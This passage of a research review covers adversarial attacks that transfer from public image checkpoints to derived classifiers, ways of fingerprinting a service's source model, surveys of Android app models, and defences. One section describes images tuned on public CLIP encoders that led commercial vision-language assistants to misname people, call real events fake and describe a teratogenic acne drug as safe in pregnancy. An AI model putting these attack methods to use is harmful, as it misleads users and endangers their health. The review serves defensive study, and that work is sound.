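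Inherited robustness also seems to stop at about the budget the publisher used. On pictures of dog breeds, with the same attack budget of 4 as in the source model's training, a classifier with only a new last layer resisted AutoAttack on 73.5% of pictures, compared with 67.3% for BitFit. With a budget of 8, BitFit did better, at 35.9% compared with 30.9%. The builder had trained both adversarially with a budget of 8, but only BitFit could change the features to suit that budget.

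When full fine-tuning starts from a random last layer, the early updates can distort good features. Hua and colleagues therefore first trained the last layer adversarially, with the rest frozen, and then fine-tuned everything. Averaged over five tasks, this raised ordinary accuracy from 76.28% to 84.01% and robust accuracy from 40.04% to 46.25%. Two thirds of the gain in robust accuracy came from the dog task. On that task, the finished model had the same ordinary accuracy and the same AutoAttack results as the model with only a new last layer, so the second stage apparently changed almost nothing. ImageNet already includes many dog breeds, so the source model's features hardly needed to change.

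A builder can use ordinary training, which takes less compute than adversarial training, to predict whether adversarially training only the last layer will be enough. Hua and colleagues found that, relative to full fine-tuning of the same kind, adversarial last-layer training did best on tasks where ordinary last-layer training also did well. The correlation was 0.896, but it is based on many pairings of just 51 models from five datasets, so it is less certain than the number of points suggests.

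Adversarial fine-tuning may not be worthwhile when there are few training pictures. Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 pictures per class. With very few, training an ordinary last layer on frozen robust features gave better ordinary accuracy and robustness than adversarial fine-tuning, in a third of the time. Adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness once there was enough data. The pet classifiers of Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. Their ordinary accuracy was 40.28% with adversarial training only during fine-tuning, compared with 86.02% when it was used only during pretraining.

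### Adversarial fine-tuning of a few selected weights

More recent research tries to reduce the builder's share of the work. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports that in a vision transformer with 85.2 million weights, the 5% with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting that 5% to zero in the finished model cut robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% left it at 39.48%.

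Their method, SAFT, runs one epoch of adversarial training to find these weights, then trains only them. It selects from the main weight matrices, so on this network it updates 3.1 million weights, or 3.6% of the total. The table gives ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8. ViT-B and ViT-S are the larger and smaller versions of one vision transformer.

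| Adversarial fine-tuning method | ViT-B | ViT-S | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.04% / 41.16% | 83.09% / 40.53% | 72.00% / 35.92% |
| LoRA | 79.51% / 38.63% | 75.57% / 34.97% | 67.29% / 29.85% |
| SAFT | 82.55% / 41.61% | 78.13% / 38.47% | 67.37% / 33.20% |

SAFT was more robust than LoRA on all three networks and trained fewer weights. On ViT-B it matched full fine-tuning. On the other two networks it trailed full fine-tuning by 1.1 to 2.7 points across the four attacks, although the paper describes this gap as about 1 point, and its ordinary accuracy was about 5 points lower. On TinyImageNet, a harder task with 200 classes, SAFT with ViT-B reached 14.34% under AutoAttack, compared with 14.92% for full fine-tuning and 4.89% for LoRA.

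The choice of weights matters more than their number. When Wang, Ding and Wang selected the 5% of weights using gradients on ordinary images, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 25.36%, compared with 44.41% when they used adversarial images. They selected the weights once, before training, but when they repeated the selection at epoch 10, only about 56% of the original weights were selected again. Updating the selection during training might therefore improve the method.

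SAFT uses less memory than full fine-tuning but is no faster. Peak memory on ViT-B fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, about 15%, because SAFT stores gradients and optimiser state for far fewer weights. Each training step took as long as in full fine-tuning because the attack and the backward pass still involve the whole network. LoRA took 46% longer per step. Developers who want to avoid most of the training time that adversarial training adds still have to rely on someone else's robust checkpoint.

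All the source models in these tests were ordinary ones, with no robust accuracy before fine-tuning. In the experiments by Hua and colleagues, a robust source raised LoRA's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9 points, three times SAFT's gain over LoRA on ViT-B. The comparison is rough because the studies used different image sizes and training settings, but SAFT may be worth trying on a robust source, where the frozen weights would already be robust.

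### Whether a robust checkpoint also helps attackers

Releasing a robust model also gives attackers a model to compute attacks on. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) argue in *Defense That Attacks* that robust models are unusually good for this. They adversarially trained 36 networks on ImageNet with a budget of 2 brightness steps and paired each with an ordinary version. To test transfer, they computed attacks on four small networks and tried them on eight larger ones, using both versions of every network. The table shows the target's average accuracy on 2,000 attacked pictures, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

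| Attack computed on | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust model | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Using a robust model gained the attacker about 6 points against ordinary targets and 35 points against robust ones. Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the models use. In a picture of an ostrich, the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on features that many networks share should work on more of them. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a few example pictures.

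Robust targets did worse than ordinary ones when the attack came from a robust model, but the 36 robust networks also classified only 50% to 72% of unattacked pictures correctly, so some of their errors have nothing to do with the attack. The attack budget was also 16, eight times the budget used in training. Adversarial training offers little protection beyond the budget it used, and a direct attack with a budget of 5 was enough to reduce these networks' accuracy to between 3% and 13%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that robust models are easy to fool with changes of the size they were trained to resist.

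None of the targets was a derived model. Every network learned the same ImageNet classes, and the attacker had none of the target's weights. Awad and colleagues found that attacks built on ordinary models also transferred well between closely related networks, such as two sizes of DenseNet, but they discounted this because an attacker rarely knows a target's design. An attacker who knows which checkpoint a builder used has a much closer match to the target. For that attacker, using the same checkpoint may matter more than the general advantage of robust models.

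For a builder who freezes robust layers, much of the risk from an attacker who has only the public checkpoint can be judged from the full-access tests. An attacker with full access can produce any picture that this attacker can, so the best full-access attack is at least as damaging as any attack computed on the checkpoint within the same budget. If the 22.66% that Shafahi and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 holds up against stronger attacks, it is a lower bound on accuracy under checkpoint attacks. With an ordinary source model, the lower bound was 0.01%. Builders who freeze robust layers gain from the release even though the attacker has the same file, and so do those who fine-tune adversarially.

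Builders who apply ordinary full fine-tuning to a robust checkpoint may lose nearly all its robustness, while the attacker can still use the robust original to find input changes that affect widely shared features. Hua and colleagues attacked each derived model with full access to it instead of from the public copy, so their experiments can't show how much this helps the attacker.

People who never use the checkpoint could be slightly worse off, judging by the 6-point gain against ordinary targets. But withholding one more robust model would do little to protect them, because others are already public. Hua and colleagues downloaded their robust source models from a public benchmark, and Awad and colleagues say they are releasing all of theirs.

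To measure the balance for derived models, researchers could retrain ordinary and robust checkpoints of the same network on the same tasks, using frozen layers, ordinary full fine-tuning and adversarial fine-tuning in turn. They could then attack each derived model with adversarial examples made on each public checkpoint, at the perturbation size used to train the robust one and at larger sizes.

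## What has been observed in real services, apps and model libraries

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker knew which source model the builder had used. Operators of real services may never publish that, so an attacker who wants to work from a public checkpoint first has to identify which one the service was built from.

### Identifying the source model from the outputs

Wang and colleagues found a way to do this with a few queries when the builder has trained only a new last layer. Such a classifier computes its scores as W · E(x) + b, so an input whose features E(x) are all zero gets the constants b as its scores. In the classifiers the team built, these constants differed so little between classes that such an input got nearly the same probability for every class. Ordinary pictures almost never produce such even probabilities.

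To make such an input, the attacker runs the feature-matching search on a candidate source model with all zeros as the target. An input that produces zeros in one public model usually doesn't in another, so only the input made for the right candidate should even out the derived model's probabilities.

The team measured evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For n classes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

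G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n

Five equal probabilities give 0. One probability of 0.96 and four of 0.01 give 0.76. The highest possible value is (n − 1)/n.

The test used seven derived models, each built on a different public source model. For each candidate source model, the team sent ten crafted images and averaged the results. The coefficient was at most 0.058 when the candidate was correct and at least 0.443 when it was wrong. Ordinary test images had a median of 0.941, the maximum for a model with 17 classes, as five of the seven had. The method also distinguished two releases of InceptionV3 that had the same design but different weights. The team suggests treating anything below 0.1 as a match.

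That threshold is less safe for classifiers with few classes. With two classes, any answer more even than 60% to 40% falls below 0.1, so a model that is undecided about a strange image would look like a match. Very uneven training data might instead cause a correct candidate to be missed, because the constants b could then differ between classes. The face classifier in the test had the same number of training pictures for every person.

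The method also fails when the builder has retrained more than the last layer. On the traffic-sign and flower classifiers, the coefficient stayed above 0.839 for every candidate source model the team tried. An attacker who sees only high values can't tell whether the source model is missing from the list or the builder retrained more than the last layer. Feature matching tends to work less well in both cases, so the attacker can move on to an easier victim.

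An operator could block this test by returning only a label and no probabilities. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, designed a method that needs only the label. For each candidate source model, the attacker takes an ordinary picture x and searches for a second picture x′ that minimises

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖

where F is the candidate's feature extractor. The search starts from plain grey and runs for 30,000 steps. The only limit on x′ is that its pixels must have valid brightness values, so it doesn't have to look like x or like anything else. This makes a close match much easier to find than in a misclassification attack.

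The attacker then sends both pictures to the derived model. If the builder used that candidate, the two pictures have nearly the same features and will usually get the same label. The attacker repeats this with many pairs and picks the candidate with the largest share of matching labels. If no candidate's share reaches a set threshold, the attacker concludes that the source model isn't on the list. The attacker can reuse the pairs because they depend only on the public model.

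Some pairs will match by chance. A classifier with two equally likely labels would match on half of all unrelated pairs, and one that put every odd-looking picture in the same class would match on all of them. So Chen and colleagues warn that a high share of matches is not proof by itself. They report that the method identifies source models accurately with few queries and still works after fine-tuning.

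Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's owner could use the same technique to check whether someone has built a weapon classifier on the model, and that an investigator could use it to trace derived models back to a tampered source.

### Models built from vendors' tutorials

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the advice companies gave customers in 2018 led to vulnerable models. They followed the published tutorials, identified each source model with the zero-feature method, and then ran their targeted attack.

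| Tutorial | Source model | Classes | Ordinary accuracy | DSSIM budget | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | InceptionV3 | 5 kinds of flower | 89.3% | 0.001 | 96.5% |
| Microsoft Cognitive Toolkit (CNTK) | VGG16 | 102 kinds of flower | 82.25% | 0.003 | 99.4% |

The researchers built both models themselves and attacked no customer's system. They trained the Google model on their own computer, using the same procedure as the cloud service. Google advertised customers who had deployed models with its transfer learning service, but the researchers chose not to attack them for ethical reasons. Before publishing, they shared the results with researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

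The Google result is the best evidence about ordinary practice. Google's tutorial trained only the last layer, and customers who wanted another method had to rewrite the sample code. Microsoft's tutorial recommended fine-tuning all of ResNet18. The team got the 99.4% success rate after switching to VGG16 and training only the last layer, which the toolkit allowed but the tutorial did not recommend.

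It is hard to predict how well the attack would have worked against Microsoft's default, because full fine-tuning largely protected the team's own flower classifier but not the classifier from the PyTorch tutorial. No one measured how many customers kept the tutorials' settings or used the resulting models where an attack would matter.

### Models inside Android apps

A model inside a phone app is easier to trace than one on a server, because the app contains the model file. Anyone can download an Android app, unpack it with free tools and compare its model with public ones.

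*Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) surveyed image-related apps on Google Play for TensorFlow Lite models. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) repeated the survey with a new collection of apps.

| | 2021 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Apps collected | 62,822 | 63,112 |
| Apps with TensorFlow Lite models | 101 | 394 |
| Models found | 267 | 1,345 |
| Unmodified Google Mobile Vision models | 182 | 1,120 |
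| Models matched to a public source model | 43 | 56 |

Both studies compared models with those on TensorFlow Hub, Google's library of public models. They first listed each model's layers by name, shape and number format, and required at least 80% similarity between the lists. They then compared the weights layer by layer and measured the longest run of consecutive identical layers as a share of all layers. For example, a 156-layer network whose first 154 layers are unchanged scores 98.7%.

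Excluding Google's unmodified models, about half of the models matched a public source model in 2021 and about a quarter in 2022. The detailed breakdown in the 2021 paper supports a count of 43 out of 85, or 50.59%, but the paper also gives the share as 61.18% in some places, which would be 52 models. Fifty-two is the number of models that resembled one in another app, so the higher percentage may come from confusing the two counts.

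Similar layers show that two models share a design, but don't prove that one was built from the other's weights. A developer could train a MobileNet, a small network that Google designed for phones, from random weights, and its layers would still match the public version's. Only 6 of the 43 matched models in 2021 shared more than 95% of their parameters with the public version, which is very strong evidence that those six were copied.

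The surveys also provide little evidence about apps in general. The 53 apps with matched models in 2022 were 0.08% of those collected, but the researchers searched for only one file format, and an app that sends its pictures to a server has no model file to find.

#### Attacking the apps' models

For the 2021 attack, Huang and colleagues chose ten matched models, all based on MobileNet, including ones that recognise plants, road conditions and skin cancers. They collected ten pictures for each model, altered them using the public source model and eleven standard attack algorithms, and gave the altered pictures to the app's model. As a control, they also computed attacks on randomly chosen public models.

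Attacks computed on the matched model succeeded 23% of the time on average, against 7% for the control. This comparison separates the effect of knowing the source model from the general tendency of attacks to transfer. But the test was small, and some of the counted successes were probably ordinary mistakes by the models. On the app that recognises Pokémon, the control succeeded exactly 20% of the time with each of the eleven algorithms, which suggests that the model mislabelled two of the ten pictures regardless of the attack.

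Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.93 between an app model's similarity to its source and the attack's success. Subtracting each model's control rate, to allow for ordinary mistakes, lowers the correlation to about 0.76. Ten models are too few to establish the size of the effect, but its direction is consistent with the theory that attacks weaken as retraining moves a model away from its source.

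The 2022 attack worked differently. Huang and Chen retrained the public source model themselves, to get a substitute closer to the app's model:

1. They matched the app's model to a public one and found which layers the developer had left unchanged.
2. They picked a class from the app's list of labels, collected pictures of it, and noted which wrong class the app's model chose most often.
3. They retrained the public model to tell those two classes apart, freezing the same layers as the developer had.
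4. They computed an untargeted attack on this two-class substitute and gave the altered pictures to the app's model.

In a trial on flower classifiers built on MobileNetV2, attacks developed on a substitute model fooled the classifier on 44% of 50 pictures, compared with 14% for attacks on the public model's own labels. With InceptionV3 the figures were 22% and 4%. Retraining more layers did not protect the flower classifier. The attack succeeded 48% of the time when only the last layer was new, and 56% to 66% of the time when the builder had also retrained 10 to 60 other layers. The attacker had retrained the substitute in the same way, so its features could have changed in a similar direction. Each figure comes from 50 pictures of one class of flower, so the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points.

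Huang and Chen report successful attacks on 38 (71.7%) of the 53 apps with matched models. They counted an attack as successful if altered pictures of the chosen class could fool the app without a person noticing the change. They set no minimum success rate, so the 71.7% includes every app on which the attack worked at all. The failures came from missing label files and from tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer, for which the researchers couldn't find enough pictures. They gave success rates for three of the apps.

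| App's task | Layers the developer retrained | Success on 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | All | 94% |
| Traffic signs | New last layer only | 76% |
| Indian banknotes | Top 28 and a new last layer | 56% |

The paper also reports improvements over the 2021 attack, but two of the three comparisons look unsound. For traffic signs and banknotes, the stated improvements both imply that the older attack succeeded 23% of the time. That was its average over the ten apps in the earlier study, and 23% of 50 pictures would be 11.5, which isn't a whole number, so the researchers probably didn't run the older attack on these two apps.

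The skin-cancer result may be weaker evidence than it appears that a fully retrained model can still be attacked through its source. If the developer retrained every layer, the match to MobileNet may rest mostly on the network's design. An attack built on a substitute with the same design, trained for the same task, might have worked even if the app's model and the substitute had started from different weights. Huang and Chen didn't try a substitute built on a different source model, which would have helped to separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared design.

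The exposed file is a bigger problem for these apps than the public source model. The attackers needed a substitute because TensorFlow Lite files don't support the gradient calculations that attacks use. Huang and Chen note that someone could convert a file back by hand, although no fixed set of rules would work for every app. An attacker who did this would have full access to the app's own model and wouldn't need the public one.

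The attacker also has to get an altered picture into an app on someone else's phone. The owner normally points the camera, so the attacker would have to tamper with the object being photographed or with a picture the owner has already saved.

### How few source models there are to guess from

Of the 56 models that Huang and Chen matched to public networks in their 2022 survey, 24 came from the first two versions of MobileNet, 17 from DeepLabv3, which labels the pixels of an image, and 9 from an object detector built on MobileNet. An attacker who prepared for only those networks would have covered 89% of these models.

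An attacker could check every candidate source model quickly. TensorFlow Hub held 91 models at the time of the 2021 study. If all of them had been suitable image models, testing each with ten images, as Wang and colleagues did, would have taken 910 queries. PyTorch's own library offered six source models for image classification in 2018, which would have taken 60 queries. An attacker can usually shorten the list by looking at the task and the vendor's tutorial.

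Model libraries are far larger now, but an attacker has fewer starting points to consider than the number of files suggests, because many files are copies or descendants of a common ancestor. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues traced on Hugging Face include only models that developers chose to publish. They leave out models that companies fine-tune from public ones and keep on their own servers, so they can't show how many private services depend on the same source.

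The most common models in the Android surveys were Google's Mobile Vision models, which apps used without retraining. They made up 68% of the models found in 2021 and 83% in 2022. An app that uses one of these runs the same model that is publicly available, so nothing in the app reduces the effect of an attack developed on the public copy.

### Images made on public models that mislead commercial systems

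Public models can also help to attack systems whose origins are unknown. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested this on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. They attacked six, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without using knowledge of the models' weights or design.

They computed the altered pictures on several public CLIP encoders at once. CLIP gives pictures and phrases comparable lists of features, so the target t can be either another picture or a few words. Starting from a picture s, the attack looks for the x′ that solves

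maximise Σ cos(f(x′), f(t)) subject to max |x′ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ 8 brightness steps

where the sum covers the encoders f and cos is again the cosine of the angle between two lists of features. The search takes 15,000 steps of projected gradient descent, with random changes to the picture along the way so that the result doesn't depend on its exact position or size. The team deliberately used methods that were about ten years old, to find out how little skill an attacker needs.

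In one test, it altered portraits of ten public figures so that their features matched those of each of the other nine, which made 90 pictures. It then asked four of the six systems who was in each picture. The other two, from OpenAI and Anthropic, refused to identify people.

| System | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
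| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The first column is the stronger evidence, because a system that misidentified a portrait only because of noise would rarely return the specific person the attacker chose.

Another test used eight photographs of well-known historical events, altered to match the words "fake news". The team asked each system five times whether each event was real. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake every time, Grok 4.2 did so 97.5% of the time, GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick 67.5% each, Qwen 3.6 Plus 47.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 37.5%. According to the paper, every system except Claude was fooled in most cases, but Qwen's rate was also below half.

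These percentages are harder to interpret than the portrait results, because the photographs really had been altered. A system might have labeled a picture fake because it detected the added noise. In a separate trial, the systems could identify an altered portrait by its visible noise when they were shown it next to the original and asked which one had been manipulated.

Some attacks targeted choices that could cause direct harm. The team altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, to match a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six systems then described it as safe to take during pregnancy in all five trials, and only Gemini recognised the medicine. The team had to allow changes of up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit, because the systems could read the name on the box. In a shopping test, every system recommended a $440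 watch over a $50 one, but all of them switched to the $50 watch after the team altered its picture to resemble a Rolex.

#### Why this doesn't reveal a source model

The study's attack was designed to work without knowledge of what was inside the commercial systems, and similar alterations fooled systems from several competing companies. The results therefore don't show that these systems were built on public CLIP models. Some of the systems may contain a public encoder, but the results don't depend on it.

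Zhang and colleagues think the attack transfers because it adds meaningful features that many models recognize. When they altered random noise to match the words "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a visible figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, and fragments of the words. They then asked Grok for a new image based on this one, and it produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking. A system that shares no weights with CLIP could still respond to such patterns if it had learned to connect pictures with words in a similar way. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of why attacks transfer.

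To show that copied weights mattered, the team would have needed a control like the one in the 2021 Android study. It could have chosen a system with a known source model and compared attacks built with that model against attacks built with unrelated models of similar quality. If the attacks built with the true source had been clearly more successful, the difference would have shown how much the copied weights add. Outsiders can't run this test on commercial systems whose makers don't disclose their components.

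Keeping the source model secret, or training a private one, would not protect a system from attacks on widely shared features, but it may force the attacker to make larger changes. When changes were limited to 4 brightness steps, the portrait attack almost never produced the chosen name, and at 8 the changes were sometimes visible. On the face and iris classifiers, where only the last layer was new, Wang and colleagues' targeted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time with changes they couldn't see. The two studies measured changes differently and attacked very different systems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

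The success rates are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve, because an attacker could try many altered pictures through a private account and publish only the ones that work. However, a long answer may reveal the attack. When asked about an altered picture of worn-out shoes, Grok recommended the shoes and mentioned the Air Jordans that the attacker had used as the target.

### Whether real attackers have done this

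None of these studies documents a real attacker fooling a model by exploiting the public model it was derived from. Wang and colleagues attacked models they had built themselves. The Android researchers attacked models from real apps, but reported no sign that anyone else had done so. Zhang and colleagues misled commercial systems with their own pictures and, in May 2026, still described such real-world attacks as something that might begin to appear.

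They also say that adversarial examples in general have had little practical effect for more than a decade. One reason is that attackers often have easier options. A sticker on a sign or an unusual input can cause a mistake without any calculation, and many attackers don't need the change to be invisible.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. An attacker who works from a public checkpoint can do nearly all the computing in private and send the operator a single picture. The operator would see an ordinary-looking input with a wrong label, and classifiers also make such mistakes when no one is attacking them. To recognise the attack, the operator would have to notice the mistake, keep the picture and compare its features in the public model with those of other pictures.

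Malicious code in model files is better documented than misclassification attacks, since researchers have found infected files on Hugging Face. It is also easier to confirm afterward, because investigators can find the code in the file.

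## Trials of defences for those who reuse a public model

People who reuse a public checkpoint can defend their own copy by altering each picture before classifying it, retraining the copy until it behaves less like the original, keeping only some of its weights, or checking its answers against other models. Researchers have tried each of these, mostly as less compute-intensive alternatives to adversarial training.

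In most of the trials, researchers computed an existing attack on the public model and ran it against a defended derived model. This measures how well the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it. An attacker who finds out can design an attack to get around that particular defence, called an adaptive attack. Wang and colleagues noted in 2018 that adaptive attacks could already bypass most existing defences against adversarial examples. A fair test therefore assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, even if some details, such as the private weights, stay secret.

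### Disturbing the picture

In the simplest defence that Wang and colleagues tried, the builder deletes a random selection of pixels from each picture before classifying it. The builder does this three times with different pixels and takes the majority label, or a random result if all three differ. The attacker has tuned the altered picture very precisely, so deleting random pixels should disrupt the attack more than the recognition of an ordinary picture. The defence needs no retraining, so the builder can add it to a classifier already in use, but the classifier must then run three times per picture instead of once.

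Deleting about 40% of the pixels reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on the face classifier from 92.6% to 30.3%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.55% to 91.4%. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 92.47% of the time. The defence often stops a picture from getting the label the attacker chose but rarely restores the correct one, so it would do little to stop a banned customer from getting past a watch list.

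The defence failed on the iris classifier because that classifier is sensitive to noise. At 2% deletion, its accuracy fell to 52%, but targeted attacks still worked 55.5% of the time.

### Retraining the copy so that it differs from the original

Feature matching works because a derived model computes nearly the same features as the public one. Wang and colleagues tried to remove that similarity. They took a finished classifier with frozen layers, unfroze all of them, and retrained it on the same pictures to minimise the usual classification error subject to

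Σ ‖w ∘ (F(x) − S(x))‖ > D

Here F(x) is the output of layer K in the public model, S(x) is the output of the same layer in the retrained copy, and the sum covers the training pictures. The factor w multiplies each feature by the total size of the weights that connect it to the next layer, so changes in influential features count for more. The builder can raise the threshold D as long as accuracy remains acceptable. Raising D increases the distance that retraining moves the features, which is e in the earlier theory.

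| Classifier | Accuracy, before and after | Targeted success, before and after | Untargeted success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.55%, 95.69% | 92.6%, 30.87% | 100%, 91.45% |
| Irises | 88.27%, 91.0% | 100%, 12.6% | 100%, 94.83% |

In the defence trial, the paper gives the success rate of targeted attacks on the iris classifier before the defence as 100%, but its main experiment gives 95.9%. With either figure, the defence stopped most targeted attacks but few untargeted ones. Retraining the face classifier took two hours, compared with several minutes for ordinary training. The builder retrains only once, and the finished classifier runs no slower.

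The retraining also prevented the zero-feature test from identifying the source model. When the candidate was the correct source model, the Gini coefficient was above 0.98 for both classifiers, whereas a match should give a value near zero.

In *Renofeation* (2020), Chin, Zhang and Marculescu went further and discarded the public weights. They first tested ResNet18 classifiers for five tasks against Rezaei and Liu's attack, which drives a single feature to an extreme value. Rezaei and Liu designed the attack mainly for classifiers with a new last layer, but it also fooled fully fine-tuned ones 14% to 89% of the time. Classifiers trained from random weights resisted it but were much less accurate.

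Renofeation tries to keep the accuracy of transfer learning without the similarity. The builder starts from random weights and trains on the new task with an added penalty:

Σ ‖S_l(x) − F_l(x)‖²

The new network is trained to reduce the gap between its outputs and those of the public model, summed over a set of layers l. It therefore learns from the public model's features without copying its weights. To keep it from imitating those features too closely, the builder randomly switches off 10% of them during training and averages the weights from many points in the training run.

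In each cell of the table, the first number is ordinary accuracy, and the second is the attack's success rate on pictures the classifier had labelled correctly.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | From scratch | Renofeation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 81.84% / 89.36% | 70.77% / 5.99% | 78.11% / 9.83% |
| Bird species | 77.67% / 50.33% | 69.76% / 6.14% | 79.03% / 3.41% |
| Human actions | 77.19% / 73.75% | 51.90% / 5.82% | 79.07% / 7.16% |
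| Indoor scenes | 75.37% / 54.75% | 59.93% / 6.73% | 76.79% / 11.08% |
| Flowers | 95.71% / 14.07% | 87.38% / 3.00% | 95.59% / 2.86% |

Only the dog classifier lost much accuracy. Chin and colleagues suggest that this is because the dog pictures are a subset of ImageNet, so the public weights contain knowledge that the new network can't recover from a small dataset. Renofeation also needed at least 90,000 training steps, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning.

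The randomness in the training was essential. Without it, the attack succeeded 60.8% of the time on human actions and 37.9% of the time on dogs against a network that had started from random weights and learned to imitate the public features. A model can therefore inherit a weakness without copying any weights, just by learning to compute similar features. This fits the equality argument, which depends on what the features are and not on how the model came to compute them.

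The success rates come from a single attack, in which Chin and colleagues drove the same feature to an extreme value in every picture. A real attacker could try hundreds of other features. But they did allow the attack to make large changes, up to 0.4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, or about 102 steps out of 255. They did not test feature matching.

### Copying only the weights the task needs

A public model can serve many tasks, so a builder with one task may need only some of its weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReMoS*, argue that the unneeded weights give attackers more to exploit, and that methods which restart from random weights sacrifice accuracy and are complicated to set up. Their method is a compromise:

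1. The builder runs pictures or texts from the new task through the public model and records how often each neuron is active.
2. The builder scores each weight by combining this record with the weight's size.
3. The builder keeps the weights that matter for the new task and resets the rest, most of which are in the upper layers.
4. The builder fine-tunes the model on the new task.

The team tested ReMoS against seven attacks, including adversarial examples and backdoors. They measured the inheritance rate, or how often inputs that trigger a weakness in the public model also mislead the derived one. The values in the table's last column are approximate because each is the ordinary inheritance rate multiplied by the share that remains after the reported reduction.

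| Weakness | Inherited after ordinary fine-tuning | Reduction with ReMoS | Still inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image models, adversarial examples | 52.6% to 58.0% | 63% to 78% | 12% to 21% |
| Image models, backdoor | 72.9% | 86% | 10% |
| Text models, adversarial examples | 64.9% to 94.7% | 40% | 39% to 57% |
| Text models, backdoors | 96.7% to 97.9% | 50% to 61% | 38% to 49% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by less than 2% for image models and less than 3% for text models. That loss is worth accepting for images, but the trigger still works on more than a third of texts, which is enough to be useful to an attacker. A builder who suspects tampering in a text model would still need a scanner for planted behaviour.

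*Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) repeats the ReMoS experiment on ResNet18 and compares ReMoS with a newer method, SeaM, which removes more of the irrelevant weights. The inheritance rate was 44% with ordinary fine-tuning, 20% with ReMoS and 12% with SeaM. ReMoS cut the rate by 55%, somewhat less than its inventors had reported for image models. In the paper's other tests, ReMoS removed only 10% of the weights of ResNet18 and 3% of those of ResNet50, which may be why SeaM did better.

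### Checking one model against others

Wang and colleagues also proposed training several derived models, each from a different public source model, and letting them vote. A picture altered to match features in one source model might not fool the others. They did not test this defence, and they described how an attacker might respond, by searching for a picture that minimises the sum of feature distances across all the source models. Earlier researchers had broken ordinary ensembles in a similar way, with full access to every member. The 2026 attack on commercial vision-language systems also optimised each picture against several public encoders at once.

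Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, kept one ordinary derived model and added a small checker for each pair of classes to choose between the two. To make a checker, the builder starts from the public model, removes the connections and filters that the two classes activate least, and trains what is left. This makes each checker different from the public model and from the other checkers.

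The ordinary model first labels each new picture. If the label is Alice, the system picks five checkers at random from those that compare Alice with someone else. It accepts the label only if all five also label it Alice, and otherwise rejects the picture.

Wu and colleagues compared this defence with the earlier ones against the feature-matching attack, on classifiers for 83 faces and 43 traffic signs. Each table cell gives ordinary accuracy, then the success rates of targeted and untargeted attacks.

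| Defence | Faces | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% / 92.5% / 99.8% | 96.5% / 43.5% / 95.2% |
| Pixel deletion | 49.0% / 4.8% / 90.8% | 90.5% / 2.3% / 40.9% |
| Feature-distance retraining | 95.1% / 20.6% / 79.0% | 94.0% / 8.4% / 62.7% |
| Five checkers | 91.6% / 6.1% / 8.5% | 92.9% / 5.6% / 8.1% |

The checkers were the only defence that stopped most untargeted attacks on both tasks. The comparison is unfair to pixel deletion on faces, because an accuracy of 49.0% suggests that the team deleted far more pixels than Wang and colleagues, who measured 91.4%.

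A simple calculation helps explain the low success rates. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of Bob so that the ordinary model labels it Alice. With 83 people, 82 checkers each compare Alice with one other person, and the five used include the one for Alice and Bob only about 6% of the time. The rest compare Alice with someone else who isn't in the picture. If the alteration had no effect on them and their outputs were random, all five would label the picture Alice about 3% of the time (1 in 32). The measured rates of 6.1% and 8.5% are not much higher, which suggests that an attack computed on the public model has little effect on the checkers.

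Ordinary pictures must pass the same test, and a single wrong checker is enough to reject a picture, which is why accuracy on faces fell by 6.5 points. Each picture also took 2.11 seconds to classify on one processor core, up from 0.54. Setting up the defence took about 36 minutes, compared with 25 for feature-distance retraining on the same graphics processor.

The checkers probably need more storage than reported. Wu and colleagues give an increase of only 3%, from 512 MB to 528 MB, because the checkers share the public weights and mainly store a record of which connections to remove. But the 14.25 MB they allow for these records is enough for only one checker, at one bit per connection in the network's two largest layers. The 83 people form 3,403 pairs, so storing a separate record for each pair would take nearly 50 GB before compression.

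#### Three encoders that vote by confidence

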